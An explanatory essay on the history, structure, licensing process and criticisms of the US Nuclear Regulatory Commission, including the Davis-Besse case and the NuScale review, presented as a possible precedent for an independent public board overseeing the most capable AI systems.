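# The Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent for an independent AGI safety board

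## What the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is and how it was set apart from politics

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear power plants in the United States. It also regulates nuclear waste and the radioactive materials that hospitals and factories use. Five commissioners head it and decide by vote. Congress created the agency in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, and it began work on January 19, 1975.

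American lawyers call the NRC an independent agency. Congress gave its commissioners fixed terms and listed the causes for which a president may remove them, so that a decision about a particular reactor would not depend on the president's wishes. Such arrangements are called insulation. The NRC has less of it than it once had. A president fired a commissioner in 2025, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled the precedent on which such removal protections rested. The agency's history now also interests people outside the nuclear field, as an example for anyone who wants a public board to oversee the most capable AI systems.

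### The Atomic Energy Commission and its two jobs

Nuclear energy in the United States began as a government monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred private companies from owning reactors or reactor fuel and put a new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in charge of nuclear energy. By 1954 nuclear electricity looked commercially feasible. Congress wanted it at competitive prices and thought private utilities would achieve that faster, as Gross (1976) recounts in *The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, a law review note. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 therefore let utilities own reactors under licence from the AEC.

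That law required the AEC both to encourage nuclear power and to regulate its safety. The NRC's *Our History* describes the resulting aim as protecting the public without burdening a young industry so heavily that it could not grow. As early as 1956, a legal commentator quoted by Gross wrote that Congress had "tried to have its cake and eat it, too". During the 1960s, a growing number of critics attacked the AEC's rules on radiation limits, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment as too weak. They came to describe the agency as "captured", meaning that it had come to serve the interests of the industry it regulated.

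In its defence, the AEC could point out that its regulatory staff had no organizational link to its research staff, and that it drew the members of its licensing boards from outside its own workforce. Many of the critics conceded this, according to Gross. They objected that the five commissioners at the top of the agency had close ties to the scientists developing the technology and had the last word on both promotion and regulation, which limited what separating the staff below them could achieve.

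Money told a similar story. The Senate Committee on Government Operations, in *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), described the AEC's regulatory division as "weak and undernourished" beside the development side. In fiscal 1974 the AEC had $386 million for developing and regulating civilian reactors, and $54 million of it, or 14 percent, went to regulation. About 1,400 of the agency's 7,439 employees worked for the regulatory division. These figures were better than they had been, since regulation had received under 4 percent in 1969. But the committee was looking ahead to an AEC projection in which 43 reactors would become 1,000 by the year 2000, and it doubted that the regulators could keep up. (The country never came near that number.)

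The Nixon administration's bill moved development work to a new agency, but it left the regulatory division unchanged and only renamed what remained of the AEC. The Senate Committee on Government Operations wanted more and rewrote that part. Its most important addition was a research office with its own staff, so that regulators would no longer have to rely on the promoters of nuclear power to learn what could go wrong. It also gave equal rank to the office that guards nuclear material against theft. An internal AEC study had called the existing safeguards "entirely inadequate", partly because they received less attention than reactor safety. Separating regulators from promoters would not have fixed that imbalance, because it arose within the regulatory division itself.

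The House approved the final text by 372 votes to 1, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 93rd Congress > House > Vote 976*, an entry in a database of congressional votes. The vote does not show near-unanimous support for an insulated regulator, because the same Act also gathered the government's scattered energy research into one agency, the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA). This was during an energy shortage, and ERDA was the part the White House had been pressing Congress to pass quickly. In the White House's *Statement by the President on Signing the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), President Ford presented the law as a step towards solving the nation's "crucial energy needs".

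Still, both supporters and opponents of nuclear power wanted separate agencies to handle promotion and safety. Ford's budget office called the split "a reform long sought by many groups" in a memo in the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974). The office expected one successor, ERDA, to start with about $4.2 billion and 7,124 employees, and the other, the NRC, with roughly $140 million and 1,900. ERDA became part of the new Department of Energy in October 1977, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), a history of the breakup by the historians of the NRC and the Department of Energy.

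The dispute in 1974 was mainly about separating the regulator from the promoters of nuclear power. Its separation from the president resulted from the form of agency that Congress chose.

### The devices of insulation

The Act created two agencies. It put a single administrator in charge of ERDA and made the NRC a collegial commission, an agency headed by several members who decide by vote. The NRC kept the AEC's arrangement of a chairman and four other members. The rules for the commission are in section 5841 of the U.S. Code's title *The Public Health and Welfare*.

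The Commission has five members, and each, including the chairman, has "equal responsibility and authority in all decisions and actions of the Commission". Each has one vote and full access to the agency's information, and a majority of the members present decides. When all five seats are filled, a president or company that wants a particular outcome has to persuade three commissioners.

**Staggered terms.** Commissioners serve five-year terms that start on July 1. The first five received terms of one, two, three, four and five years, so that afterwards one term would expire each summer. Someone appointed to a seat vacated mid-term serves only the rest of that term, which keeps the rotation in order. Staggering the terms delays a president from appointing a majority. If every commissioner serves a full term, a president who takes office in January fills one seat that summer and has appointed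 a majority by the third summer, about two and a half years in. Over a single four-year presidency, the president fills four of the five seats.

No more than three commissioners may belong to the same political party. A president may give the remaining seats to independents, because Congress did not reserve them for the opposition. The limit matters most late in a presidency, when enough commissioners' terms have expired that the president could otherwise fill nearly the whole commission with members of one party.

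**Senate confirmation.** The president appoints commissioners "by and with the advice and consent of the Senate". This restrains the president, but senators are elected politicians too, so commissioners gain their distance from politics only after politicians have chosen them. The Senate Committee on Government Operations had wanted the membership to cover reactor safety, health science and environmental science. The current section of the U.S. Code sets only one personal qualification, American citizenship, so a president can fill all five seats without appointing an engineer.

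**For-cause removal protection.** The statute lets a president remove a commissioner "for inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". It does not list policy disagreement as a cause, but it also does not say that the three listed causes are the only ones. The protection has therefore always depended on courts reading the list as complete and on the Constitution allowing Congress to limit removal to those causes. Presidents seldom tested the clause. Breakthrough Journal's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*, an explainer from a publication that favours reform of the agency, describes the removal power as a safeguard against commissioners who are not doing their job, and criticizes presidents for rarely using it even when the commission was inefficient.

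The commission can act only with a quorum, the smallest number of members who must take part, which is "at least three members present". This prevents a chairman and one ally from running the agency by themselves, although two votes are enough when exactly three members attend. The rule also creates a weakness, because the commission cannot do business if three seats are empty. A president who stops nominating people, or a Senate that stops confirming them, can bring this about without anyone being fired, by waiting for terms to expire.

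To separate commissioners from industry, the same section also bars them from holding any other job or carrying on any other business while they serve.

### What stayed in political hands

Congress let the president choose the chairman, who serves "during the pleasure of the President", in the words of the U.S. Code, so a president can demote the chairman to ordinary commissioner at any time and for any reason. An amendment in 1975 made the chairman the agency's principal executive officer, who supervises the staff and oversees spending, and a reorganization in 1980, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant, strengthened the position further. If one of the sitting commissioners is acceptable, a new president can gain influence over the NRC on the first day by making that commissioner chairman, without waiting three summers for commissioners' terms to expire.

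The commission's budget was never insulated from politics either. The commissioners may revise the agency's estimates and divide its money among major programmes, but the request goes through the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, and Congress decides the total. An agency in this position can decide a licensing case independently but still lack the money for the reviewers it wants. Breakthrough Journal adds that, more recently, the commission's rules have also needed approval from the White House office that reviews regulations.

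Congress can rewrite the law, and it has sometimes done so in great detail. A 1983 law ordered the NRC to station at least one permanent inspector at every plant whose construction was more than 15 percent complete. In 1987 Congress barred flights carrying plutonium between foreign countries through American airspace unless the NRC had certified the container, and it required that a full-scale container be tested by dropping it from an aircraft's maximum cruising altitude. The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019 directed the agency to reform how it regulates. Congress could also abolish the NRC, as it abolished the AEC. Wellock and Boyle end their history in the early 1980s, when both the NRC and the Department of Energy survived attempts to dismantle them.

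The 1974 Act thus gave the agency fairly narrow protection. Sitting commissioners could vote on a licence or a rule without fear of losing their jobs over it, but elected officials still chose the agency's leaders, set its budget and defined its legal duties.

### From application to operation

The NRC inherited the AEC's procedure for licensing reactors, which Gross describes as it stood in the mid-1970s. A utility that wanted to build a plant applied for a construction permit and submitted a preliminary safety analysis and an environmental report. The agency's technical staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of up to fifteen experts from outside the government, examined the application for about a year. The law then required a public hearing, even if nobody objected. Three people presided, one of them a lawyer and the other two usually chosen for technical knowledge.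 Anyone whose interests the plant might affect could ask to join the case as an intervenor, a full party with the right to present evidence and cross-examine witnesses.

The legal test for a permit was "reasonable assurance" that the utility could build and run the plant at that site "without undue risk to the health and safety of the public". Neither phrase is defined by a number, and much of the later argument over the NRC is about how much assurance is reasonable and how much risk is undue.

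The permit allowed the utility to build the plant, but the utility needed a second licence to operate it. This time a hearing took place only if an intervenor asked for one and could show an affected interest. The commissioners could review the hearing boards' decisions. Since 1989 the NRC's rules have also allowed a combined licence for construction and operation. For the combined licences of the 2010s, the commissioners conducted the mandatory hearings themselves and then voted on whether to issue each licence.

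Oversight continues after the vote. Resident inspectors are NRC employees who work at the plant every day. They monitor construction and then operation, and they report to the agency, so the NRC does not have to rely entirely on what the owner chooses to tell it.

### The idea of an AGI safety board

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. An AGI safety board, which does not currently exist, would be a public body with the power to license the most capable AI systems, set conditions on their development or use, and halt them.

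The NRC has most of the parts needed for an independent AGI safety board. Its licensing system requires developers to show that a reactor is safe before it runs. Its advisory committee brings in experts who work for neither the agency nor the applicant, and its resident inspectors observe private facilities from the inside. The AEC's history is also relevant, because a government that wants a powerful technology for its economy and defence will be tempted to let the same officials promote and regulate it. The United States did this with nuclear power for twenty years before Congress ended the arrangement. Fixed terms and protection from removal are appealing because a president who wants a valuable project to succeed is likely to dislike a decision to halt it.

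The commission has operated for half a century, and its critics disagree about what is wrong with it. Safety advocates accuse it of serving the companies it was supposed to regulate and tolerating hazards it should have made them fix. Many supporters of nuclear power say it kept demanding more precautions that brought less and less benefit, until hardly anyone could afford to build a reactor. Critics of independent agencies in general object to leaving decisions this important to commissioners whom neither voters nor the president can easily remove.

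## The charge that the commission served the industry it regulated

Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission partly because critics thought the nuclear industry had captured it. By the 1980s critics were saying the same of the NRC. Regulatory capture can happen without bribery or even bad faith. A power company knows what a proposed safety requirement would cost and can send engineers and lawyers to argue against it. The people living near its plants would gain a small reduction in an already small risk, and most never hear of the proposal. Officials who spend years listening mainly to the industry may come to share its view of what is reasonable.

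The accusers include the Union of Concerned Scientists, a nonprofit that analyses nuclear safety, as well as congressional Democrats and a few commissioners who lost important votes. Some complaints came from inside the agency. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, collected some of them in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996). The title quotes an NRC manager who complained in 1987 that the agency had needlessly given in to industry pressure. POGO also cited a 1993 report by the NRC's Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, in which inspectors complained that they were discouraged from looking for violations. POGO chose these examples to make a case, so they show that such complaints existed but not how common they were.

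The most familiar explanation for capture is the revolving door. An official who hopes to work for a power company later has a reason not to anger it now. The ban on outside jobs for commissioners ends when they leave office, although general ethics laws put some limits on former officials. A regulator that wants staff who have run reactors also has to hire many of them from the companies it regulates. But the best-documented cases against the NRC involve its reliance on companies for information, its reluctance to shut a running plant, and pressure from the members of Congress who set its budget, none of which depends on anyone's career plans.

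### The 1987 House report on "coziness"

In December 1987 the Democrats on the House Subcommittee on General Oversight and Investigations finished a report, which the subcommittee published as *NRC coziness with industry* (1988). They concluded that the NRC had behaved like "the advocate for, and not the regulator of, the nuclear industry", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *House Panel Calls for Firing of Nuclear Commissioner*. They described closed meetings with industry leaders after which the agency gave in to "ultimatums". In one of their examples, the NRC left drug and alcohol use by plant workers to the companies instead of writing a binding rule, even though reports of such use were rising.

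The Democrats also asked President Reagan to fire Commissioner Thomas Roberts for malfeasance, one of the three causes for removal in the statute. They accused him of destroying evidence about the leak of sensitive NRC documents to a Louisiana utility under investigation. Roberts denied the charges point by point.

The report contained little new information, and the subcommittee adopted it by 3 votes to 2 along party lines. The two Republicans called it "overly critical and in some cases vicious". But they agreed with the Democrats that Congress should create a unit outside the NRC to investigate wrongdoing of this kind, so members of both parties distrusted the agency's internal investigations.

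The NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, replied that nine of the country's 108 licensed plants were then shut for safety deficiencies. "Surely that is evidence that we are a tough regulator," he said. An industry lobbyist complained that the NRC was unpredictable and made life harder for utilities.

In its first 28 years, the NRC issued only one order to shut down an operating power plant. That was at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, also in 1987, after the agency discovered control room staff asleep on duty. This is compatible with Zech's figure because a plant can stay shut without an order if its owner stops the reactor for some reason and the NRC then withholds its agreement to a restart. The agency was evidently more willing to keep a reactor shut than to shut down one that was running and earning money.

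### Davis-Besse: the suspected cracks and the delay

That reluctance mattered most at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant on Lake Erie in Ohio. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reconstructed the events there in its 2004 report *Nuclear Regulation*.

The reactor at Davis-Besse sits in a steel vessel full of hot water under high pressure. The water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. The vessel's lid, called the head, is 18 feet across and 6 inches thick, and 69 vertical tubes called nozzles pass through it, most of them for the control rods. A nozzle that cracks along its length will leak. A crack around its circumference is more dangerous, because the nozzle may snap and the pressure may eject it, and the reactor would then lose cooling water through the hole.

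In the spring of 2001, workers found large circumferential cracks in nozzles at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. The NRC and the industry identified 12 reactors, including Davis-Besse, that already had cracked nozzles or were very likely to develop them. In August the NRC asked their owners to inspect the nozzles by December 31, 2001, or explain why it was safe to wait. An inspection required shutting down the reactor, and Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until a refuelling shutdown planned for March 31, 2002.

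The NRC had good reason to suspect a leak. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked and leaking nozzles, and three of the six had circumferential cracks. A FirstEnergy manager agreed that cracks and leakage were likely. The plant's operating rules allowed no leakage through this part of the reactor. In mid-September NRC staff checked the plant against five safety principles and concluded that it failed four. They drafted an order to shut it down by the end of the year and sent the draft to the commissioners on November 21.

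The NRC never issued the order. At the end of November, agency officials told FirstEnergy about it and asked whether the company could do anything to persuade them to drop it. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down the reactor by February 16, lower its operating temperature from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit, and assign an operator to start the emergency cooling by hand if a nozzle broke. One NRC official regarded these measures as "window dressing". The agency accepted them within days, and learned only afterwards that the operator would do this on top of his regular duties.

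A risk calculation helped persuade some of the staff. They put the chance that a cracked nozzle would cause a serious loss of coolant at about 1 in 50 per year. FirstEnergy supplied an estimate of about 1 in 370 for the chance that such an accident would damage the reactor core. Multiplying the two gives a chance of core damage of about 1 in 18,500 per year. Under its guidance for licence changes, the NRC generally refused any that added 1 in 100,000 per year or more to that risk, so the estimate was more than five times the limit.

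NRC officials argued that the plant would run in this condition for only seven weeks. The agency's written assessment put the added risk over that period at about 1 in 200,000, ten times the level its guidance allowed for relaxing a plant's operating rules. Officials later said they had not used this number, but GAO found nothing in the records to support them. Three engineering professors who advised GAO found that the staff had also ignored corrosion and had not estimated their margin of error, which the professors thought was large enough to make the result nearly useless.

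### The cavity and the two investigations

FirstEnergy shut the reactor down in mid-February 2002. Workers cleared about 900 pounds of boric acid from the head and found three cracked nozzles, and on March 7 they discovered a hole in the head the size of a pineapple. Leaking acid had eaten through the carbon steel down to a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick. The lining, which was never meant to hold the reactor's pressure, had bulged and begun to crack.

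If it had burst, the reactor would have lost coolant, and the core would probably have melted unless the backup systems worked. The NRC later estimated in a preliminary analysis that the head could have lasted another 2 to 13 months. Two months would have lasted until mid-April 2002, about two weeks after FirstEnergy had originally wanted to shut the reactor down.

The Inspector General reported on December 30, 2002, that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He also found that the NRC seemed to have raised its standard of proof without saying so. It was supposed to act when it lacked reasonable assurance that a plant was safe, but its staff had wanted absolute proof of a problem. At Davis-Besse, the only way to prove that the nozzles leaked was to shut down the reactor and inspect them. The Union of Concerned Scientists likewise told GAO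 that an agency that insisted on irrefutable proof would probably never order a shutdown.

The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, answered for all five commissioners within ten days. Meserve (2003), in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, called most of the findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He pointed out that the August request had allowed owners to justify a later date, and that FirstEnergy had done so. The relevant experts on the staff had agreed unanimously that no significant safety concern prevented the plant from running until February 16. When workers inspected the nozzles, they found cracks of the size and type the staff had predicted. Nobody at the agency had known about the hole, and Meserve thought it unfair to judge the staff's decision about the cracks by the corrosion discovered later. He conceded that the staff should have written down their reasons at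 the time.

This is a good defence of the judgement about cracks, but it is weaker on corrosion. The NRC's own staff had warned in a 1994 memo that coolant leaking through a cracked nozzle could corrode the head, though they thought the damage would take at least six to nine years to become dangerous. French plants had recognized the problem and taken precautions. The staff were also less united than Meserve implied. Some told managers they were uneasy, though none said a nozzle was likely to break off, and one official told GAO he had favoured the shutdown order.

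GAO found no records that supported or refuted the Inspector General's claim of a financial motive, largely because the NRC had kept no account of the meeting where it made the decision. The NRC sent FirstEnergy its explanation a year late. GAO concluded that the process lacked credibility and could not tell whether the decision itself had been reasonable.

### Relying on the company's account

The hole had been growing for at least four years while NRC inspectors worked at the plant every day. They had plenty of clues. The plant's unexplained coolant leakage was about 0.06 gallons per minute or less until mid-1998, then rose to as much as 0.8. In 1999 FirstEnergy repaired a faulty valve that accounted for much of the leakage, but the rate still varied between 0.15 and 0.25, well above its old level. Between late 1998 and May 2001, workers had to clean the building's air coolers 28 times,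 and boric acid and rust clogged the radiation monitors hundreds of times. A FirstEnergy official said that in 2000 he showed an inspector photographs of rust-coloured acid on the head. The inspector did not remember them, and he told GAO that they would not have worried him anyway.

None of this broke a limit that would have forced the NRC to act. The agency allowed up to 1 gallon per minute of unexplained leakage, and FirstEnergy later calculated that the nozzle beside the hole had leaked 0.025 gallons per minute. The inspectors also assumed that the company would clean the head before restarting the reactor in 2000. Company records indicated that it had, but workers had left some of the acid in place because the restart schedule gave them too little time.

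That year the NRC introduced its Reactor Oversight Process, which is still its main defence against the charge of laxity. The agency combines inspection findings with performance figures that the plants report, such as equipment failures and unplanned power changes. It then gives each plant colour ratings, from green (acceptable) through white and yellow to red, and spends more time inspecting plants with poor results. Even Paul Gunter, an anti-nuclear campaigner, called the process an improvement on what came before, in his *Summary of Testimony of Paul Gunter* (2006) for a House hearing.

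But Davis-Besse received only green ratings until workers found the hole. The NRC inspected it less because it had a reputation as a well-run plant. The new process also made some of the clues harder to see, because inspectors could no longer mention minor problems in their reports. The NRC later acknowledged an "institutional failure" in its oversight of the 2000 shutdown, according to a memo by the Inspector General, Bell (2004), *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*. GAO wanted the agency to look for early signs that a company was putting production ahead of safety. The NRC refused, saying this would draw it into managing the plants.

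The industry also inspects itself. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced operators to review each plant and keeps their reports confidential. The confidentiality is meant to let plant staff speak more freely to colleagues than they would to an agency that can fine them, but it also makes it easy for the regulator to assume that somebody else has checked the plant. At a House hearing on the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, Representative Edward Markey asked the NRC's chairman, Kenneth Carr, about serious problems that the institute had recorded there. Carr had not read the reports and knew of nobody at the NRC who had. He answered that Seabrook had no deficiency serious enough to justify refusing it a licence.

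Defenders of this system can point out that GAO described the Davis-Besse corrosion as the most serious safety problem at an American plant since Three Mile Island, 23 years earlier. Going that long without a worse problem is somewhat reassuring, but serious accidents should be rare even under a bad regulator. Before the cracking problem, Davis-Besse's estimated risk of core damage was roughly 1 in 20,000 per year. A fleet of 104 reactors with that risk would have one such accident about every 190 years on average. If poor oversight made every reactor ten times as dangerous, the fleet would still have about a 30 percent chance of going 23 years without a core damage accident.

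### Pressure through the budget

By the late 1990s the industry was complaining that the NRC had become too harsh, a complaint that a captured agency would not normally provoke. At a Senate hearing on July 30, 1998, the head of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's main lobby, objected to "a dramatic rise in enforcement actions" that he said had nothing to do with safety, according to the lobby's press release, *Outdated NRC Regulatory Process Diverts Nuclear Industry Resources from Safety Focus* (1998), on Newswise.

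Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico, who chaired the Senate subcommittee responsible for the NRC's budget, agreed with the industry. In 1998 he threatened to cut $90 million from that budget, as Mother Jones reported in *Senator Strangelove* (1999). The cut was about 18 percent of the agency's request. The NRC's chairman, Shirley Ann Jackson, warned that it would eliminate over 700 of the agency's 2,934 staff, more than 500 of them from power plant oversight. In her *Statement by the Chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1998), she also observed that many of the subcommittee's criticisms were familiar complaints from the industry.

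The Senate passed a much smaller cut that summer, of $17.8 million, or under 4 percent. Even so, the agency cut back reactor inspections and some safety research, among other steps it took in response to Congress, according to a July letter from Jackson to Domenici (NRC, 1998). She wrote that the House and Senate bills had served "as a catalyst" for a new approach to regulation in the following year's budget.

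In 1999 the NRC also closed its office for studying operating experience at reactors, which it had created after GAO recommended that it learn from such experience systematically. GAO later suggested that the closure may have contributed to the agency's ignorance about boric acid. NRC commissioner Dicus (1999) described the closure to Congress as a way to reduce management overhead, so attributing it to the Senate's threat is partly conjecture.

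Domenici was an elected senator acting within the Constitution, and he may have been right that some rules were too strict. Still, the episode shows a limit of insulating an agency from politics. The NRC's reactor inspections could change without anyone firing a commissioner, because Congress decided how much the agency could spend, even though licensees' fees paid for most of its budget.

### The votes after Fukushima

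The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan led to two disputes in which the commissioners overruled their staff. The first concerned 31 American reactors with Mark I and Mark II containment buildings, the same general family as those at Fukushima. In a severe accident, steam and hydrogen can build up until the containment fails. A vent relieves the pressure, but it also releases radioactive material once the fuel has melted. A filter on the vent would catch much of that material.

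In its *Evaluation of Options*, the NRC's staff estimated that vents able to work in a severe accident would cost about $2 million per plant, and vents with filters about $15 million. For all 31 reactors, that comes to roughly $62 million without filters or $465 million with them. The staff recommended the filters, but on March 19, 2013, the commissioners required only the severe-accident vents and gave the staff a year to prepare the technical case for a possible rule on filtering.

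The commission voted 3 to 2 against ordering filters, according to *Nuclear Regulator Majority Vote Disregards Agency Staff Safety Recommendation* (2013), a press release by the campaign group Beyond Nuclear on Common Dreams. Of the two in the minority, Chairwoman Allison Macfarlane wanted to order the filters immediately, while Commissioner William Ostendorff preferred the slower route of writing a rule. The Nuclear Energy Institute praised the postponement, ENR reported in *NRC Moves on a Post-Fukushima Recommendation*.

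This vote is weak evidence that the industry had captured the commission. The staff had compared costs and benefits using a standard value of $2,000 for each person-rem of radiation avoided. (A person-rem is one rem, a unit of radiation dose, received by one person.) They repeated the comparison with updated values and also weighed factors that are hard to price, such as the value of an extra barrier and the practice of other countries. A commissioner could give those factors less weight than the staff did for reasons other than favouring the industry.

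The other dispute is more troubling. In 2012 the NRC ordered every plant to keep portable pumps, generators and hoses for accidents worse than its designers had planned for. It also told owners to use current science to recalculate the flood and earthquake hazards at their sites. About two-thirds of the plants faced flood hazards beyond their original design, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation*. The staff's draft rule would have required owners to protect the emergency equipment against the recalculated hazards, but in January 2019 three of the five commissioners removed that requirement.

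One of the two dissenters, Jeff Baran, called the change "a complete U-turn" in a letter to senators that the NRC (2019) published. He wrote that the commission had repeatedly and unanimously found the requirement necessary for adequate protection of the public. Owners could now prepare for floods using estimates that engineers had made decades earlier. The other dissenter, Stephen Burns, said the change would "significantly weaken" the agency's most lasting response to Fukushima, as Exchange Monitor reported in *Divided NRC Approves Post-Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule*.

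The majority replied that the requirement rested on a kind of internal memorandum that the commission should not use to impose binding duties. They also told the staff to keep examining the new hazards plant by plant and to decide whether any licence needed changing. Baran objected that this review had always been a separate task, and that being able to fix individual plants did not justify leaving equipment across the country exposed.

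But Baran also reported that nobody who commented on the draft rule, including the companies, had questioned the need for the requirement. His discussion with the Nuclear Energy Institute was about how and when it would take effect. This makes it harder to see the vote as obedience to industry. The majority may have shared the industry's general dislike of new rules or had their own view of what the law allowed, but they do not seem to have been carrying out a public request from the industry.

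### Telling capture from an honest judgement about cost

An honest regulator, like a captured one, will reject some safety measures because they cost too much. Meserve wrote that the NRC must first ensure adequate protection of the public, and only then may it consider the burden on companies. One sign of capture would therefore be officials deciding what was affordable and then adjusting their idea of adequate protection to fit. To check for this, an outsider needs to see the reasons officials wrote down before they knew the outcome.

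The 2013 decision does fairly well on this test, because the staff published their cost estimates and assumptions before the vote. Davis-Besse does badly. In 2019 the majority gave reasons, but their procedural argument did not explain why protection the commission had called necessary was no longer so. New evidence that the floods were less likely, or that the equipment would survive them anyway, would have been a better explanation.

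Comparisons with other regulators also help, but they can mislead. France, Sweden and Japan took nozzle cracking more seriously than the NRC did, and Japan replaced the reactor heads it considered most vulnerable before anyone had found a crack in them. Yet Japan's regulator was lax about tsunamis, and investigators later described it as having been captured before Fukushima.

The industry's greater access to the NRC is easier to document than the commission's motives. In 2000 the Inspector General found that the NRC had shared an internal policy paper with the Nuclear Energy Institute and then misled Congressman Markey about it, according to Public Citizen's *Inspector General Finds Nuclear Agency Misled Congressman* (2000). Sharing the paper privately is evidence that the NRC had a closer relationship with the industry than with other parties, whatever the merits of the policy.

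The most useful evidence would come from ordinary decisions, because Davis-Besse became famous for going wrong and cannot settle the charge by itself. NRC officials told GAO that they made about 1,500 licensing decisions a year using the same process as for Davis-Besse. Honest mistakes should leave some plants with needless expense and others with too little protection. If a random sample of these decisions showed that the agency's errors nearly always saved companies money, capture would be a much better explanation than bad luck.

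## The charge that the commission was too cautious

Many supporters of nuclear power think the NRC erred by being too cautious, and that the cost of its precautions pushed power companies towards coal and gas, which do more harm. Reactor developers make this case, as does the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that campaigns for nuclear power. President Trump adopted it in a May 2025 executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). He wrote that the NRC had "tried to insulate Americans from the most remote risks" without enough regard for how this harmed the country.

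### Blame for accidents but not for missing plants

Critics first argue that the NRC's incentives favor too much caution. If the NRC licenses a reactor that later melts down, Congress will hold hearings on who approved it. If the NRC makes a safe reactor too expensive to build, a utility may run a coal plant instead, but people made ill by the smoke will not trace their illness to the NRC. An official who wants to avoid blame should therefore always ask for another study. Josiah Neeley, an energy analyst quoted in the R Street Institute's *A Nuclear Renaissance?*, said that if no new plant ever opened, the NRC would be "fine with that" and would not see it as a failure.

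Accidents also tend to lead to rules that nobody later removes, because a decade without an accident creates no similar pressure to drop them. The free-market R Street Institute (2018) argued that Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima each changed the NRC's culture and raised the industry's costs.

Nordhaus (2023), the Breakthrough Institute's founder, told a House subcommittee in *TESTIMONY* that air pollution causes 200,000 excess deaths a year in the United States and that a substantial share of the pollution comes from generating electricity. He accused the NRC of considering the dangers of nuclear plants but not the dangers of failing to build them. The 200,000 deaths include those caused by pollution from traffic and factories, so the figure does not measure how many lives more reactors would have saved. That would depend on how many reactors companies would have built under looser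 rules and which other plants those reactors would have replaced. But coal smoke is deadly enough that even a modest number of extra reactors could have saved many lives.

The incentive argument does not fit the Davis-Besse case, in which the NRC let a company postpone an inspection that NRC staff had wanted sooner. One explanation is that a running plant has an owner, workers and customers who will complain if the agency shuts it down, while an unbuilt plant has far fewer defenders. The NRC could therefore be too lenient with operating reactors and too strict with new ones, and both groups of critics could be partly right.

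### Paying the regulator by the hour

A company that applies for a reactor licence pays for the time NRC staff spend on the application. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) gives the standard rate as $337 an hour. Trump's order described "prolonged timelines that maximize fees", which suggests that the agency profits from being slow.

Congress sets the NRC's budget, so charging more for a slow review does not give the agency more money to spend that year. The law requires it to recover nearly all of that budget, apart from certain excluded activities, from the companies it regulates. For fiscal 2026 the NRC had to collect $818.8 million. It expected $188.2 million, or 23 percent, to come from charges for specific services such as licence reviews and inspections. The rest was to come from annual fees, mostly paid by companies that already hold licences. If a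 slow review brings in another million dollars, the agency collects a million less in annual fees. A heavy workload might help it justify a larger budget the following year, but that is a much weaker incentive than keeping the extra money would be.

A better version of the complaint is that the applicant pays for the NRC's inefficiency. Nordhaus told Congress that applicants could not dispute the hourly rate or the number of hours, and had no remedy when a review exceeded its estimate. A large utility can absorb such a bill, but a start-up with no product to sell may run out of money.

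Companies with unusual designs may also have to pay for the time the regulator spends learning about them. Rod Adams, who founded a reactor company that later closed, calculated in a comment on a 2015 NRC blog post that a developer might pay $5,600 an hour to teach 20 NRC employees how its technology worked. Nordhaus wanted a cap on each applicant's bill, with Congress paying for any overrun. In June 2026 the NRC adopted fixed caps to carry out Trump's order. The caps make costs more predictable but could discourage reviewers from pursuing a problem they discover late.

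### NuScale's design review

The best-documented example is NuScale, a company that designs small reactors. It began paying the NRC for preliminary discussions in 2008 and applied at the end of 2016 for a design certification, the NRC's approval of a standard design that companies can then use at many sites. NuScale's reactor module would produce 50 megawatts of electricity, about a twentieth as much as a large reactor, and cool its core by natural circulation instead of pumps. The staff finished their safety review in August 2020, and the NRC issued the certification in January 2023, Fortune (2023) reported.

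The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby, thought a simpler and safer reactor should have been cheaper to review. Its *Recommendations for Enhancing the Safety Focus of New Reactor Regulatory Reviews* (2018) reported that NuScale expected to pay the NRC $67 million to $77 million in total, including $12 million for the preliminary discussions. By the institute's account, the NRC had originally forecast $40 million for the review, and NuScale's design had only a third as many safety systems as a large plant. The cost of design reviews had also risen more than fourfold in two decades, after inflation. A design certified in 1997 cost $24 million to review, in 2017 dollars, while one still under review in 2015 had already cost $95 million.

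But fees were a small part of what NuScale spent. The company said it had spent more than $500 million developing the information for its application (World Nuclear News, *NuScale SMR receives US design certification approval*). If its forecast of the fees was right, they were at most about 15 percent of that. Bradford (2015), in *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews*, the blog post Adams replied to, argued on the NRC's behalf that most of the cost of a new reactor comes from designing and testing it. This is a fair answer to people who confuse the whole cost with the NRC's bill, but it does not settle how much of the testing and paperwork a careful company would have done without the NRC. NuScale's application was 12,000 pages long, and the company gave the agency access to 2 million more pages of supporting documents.

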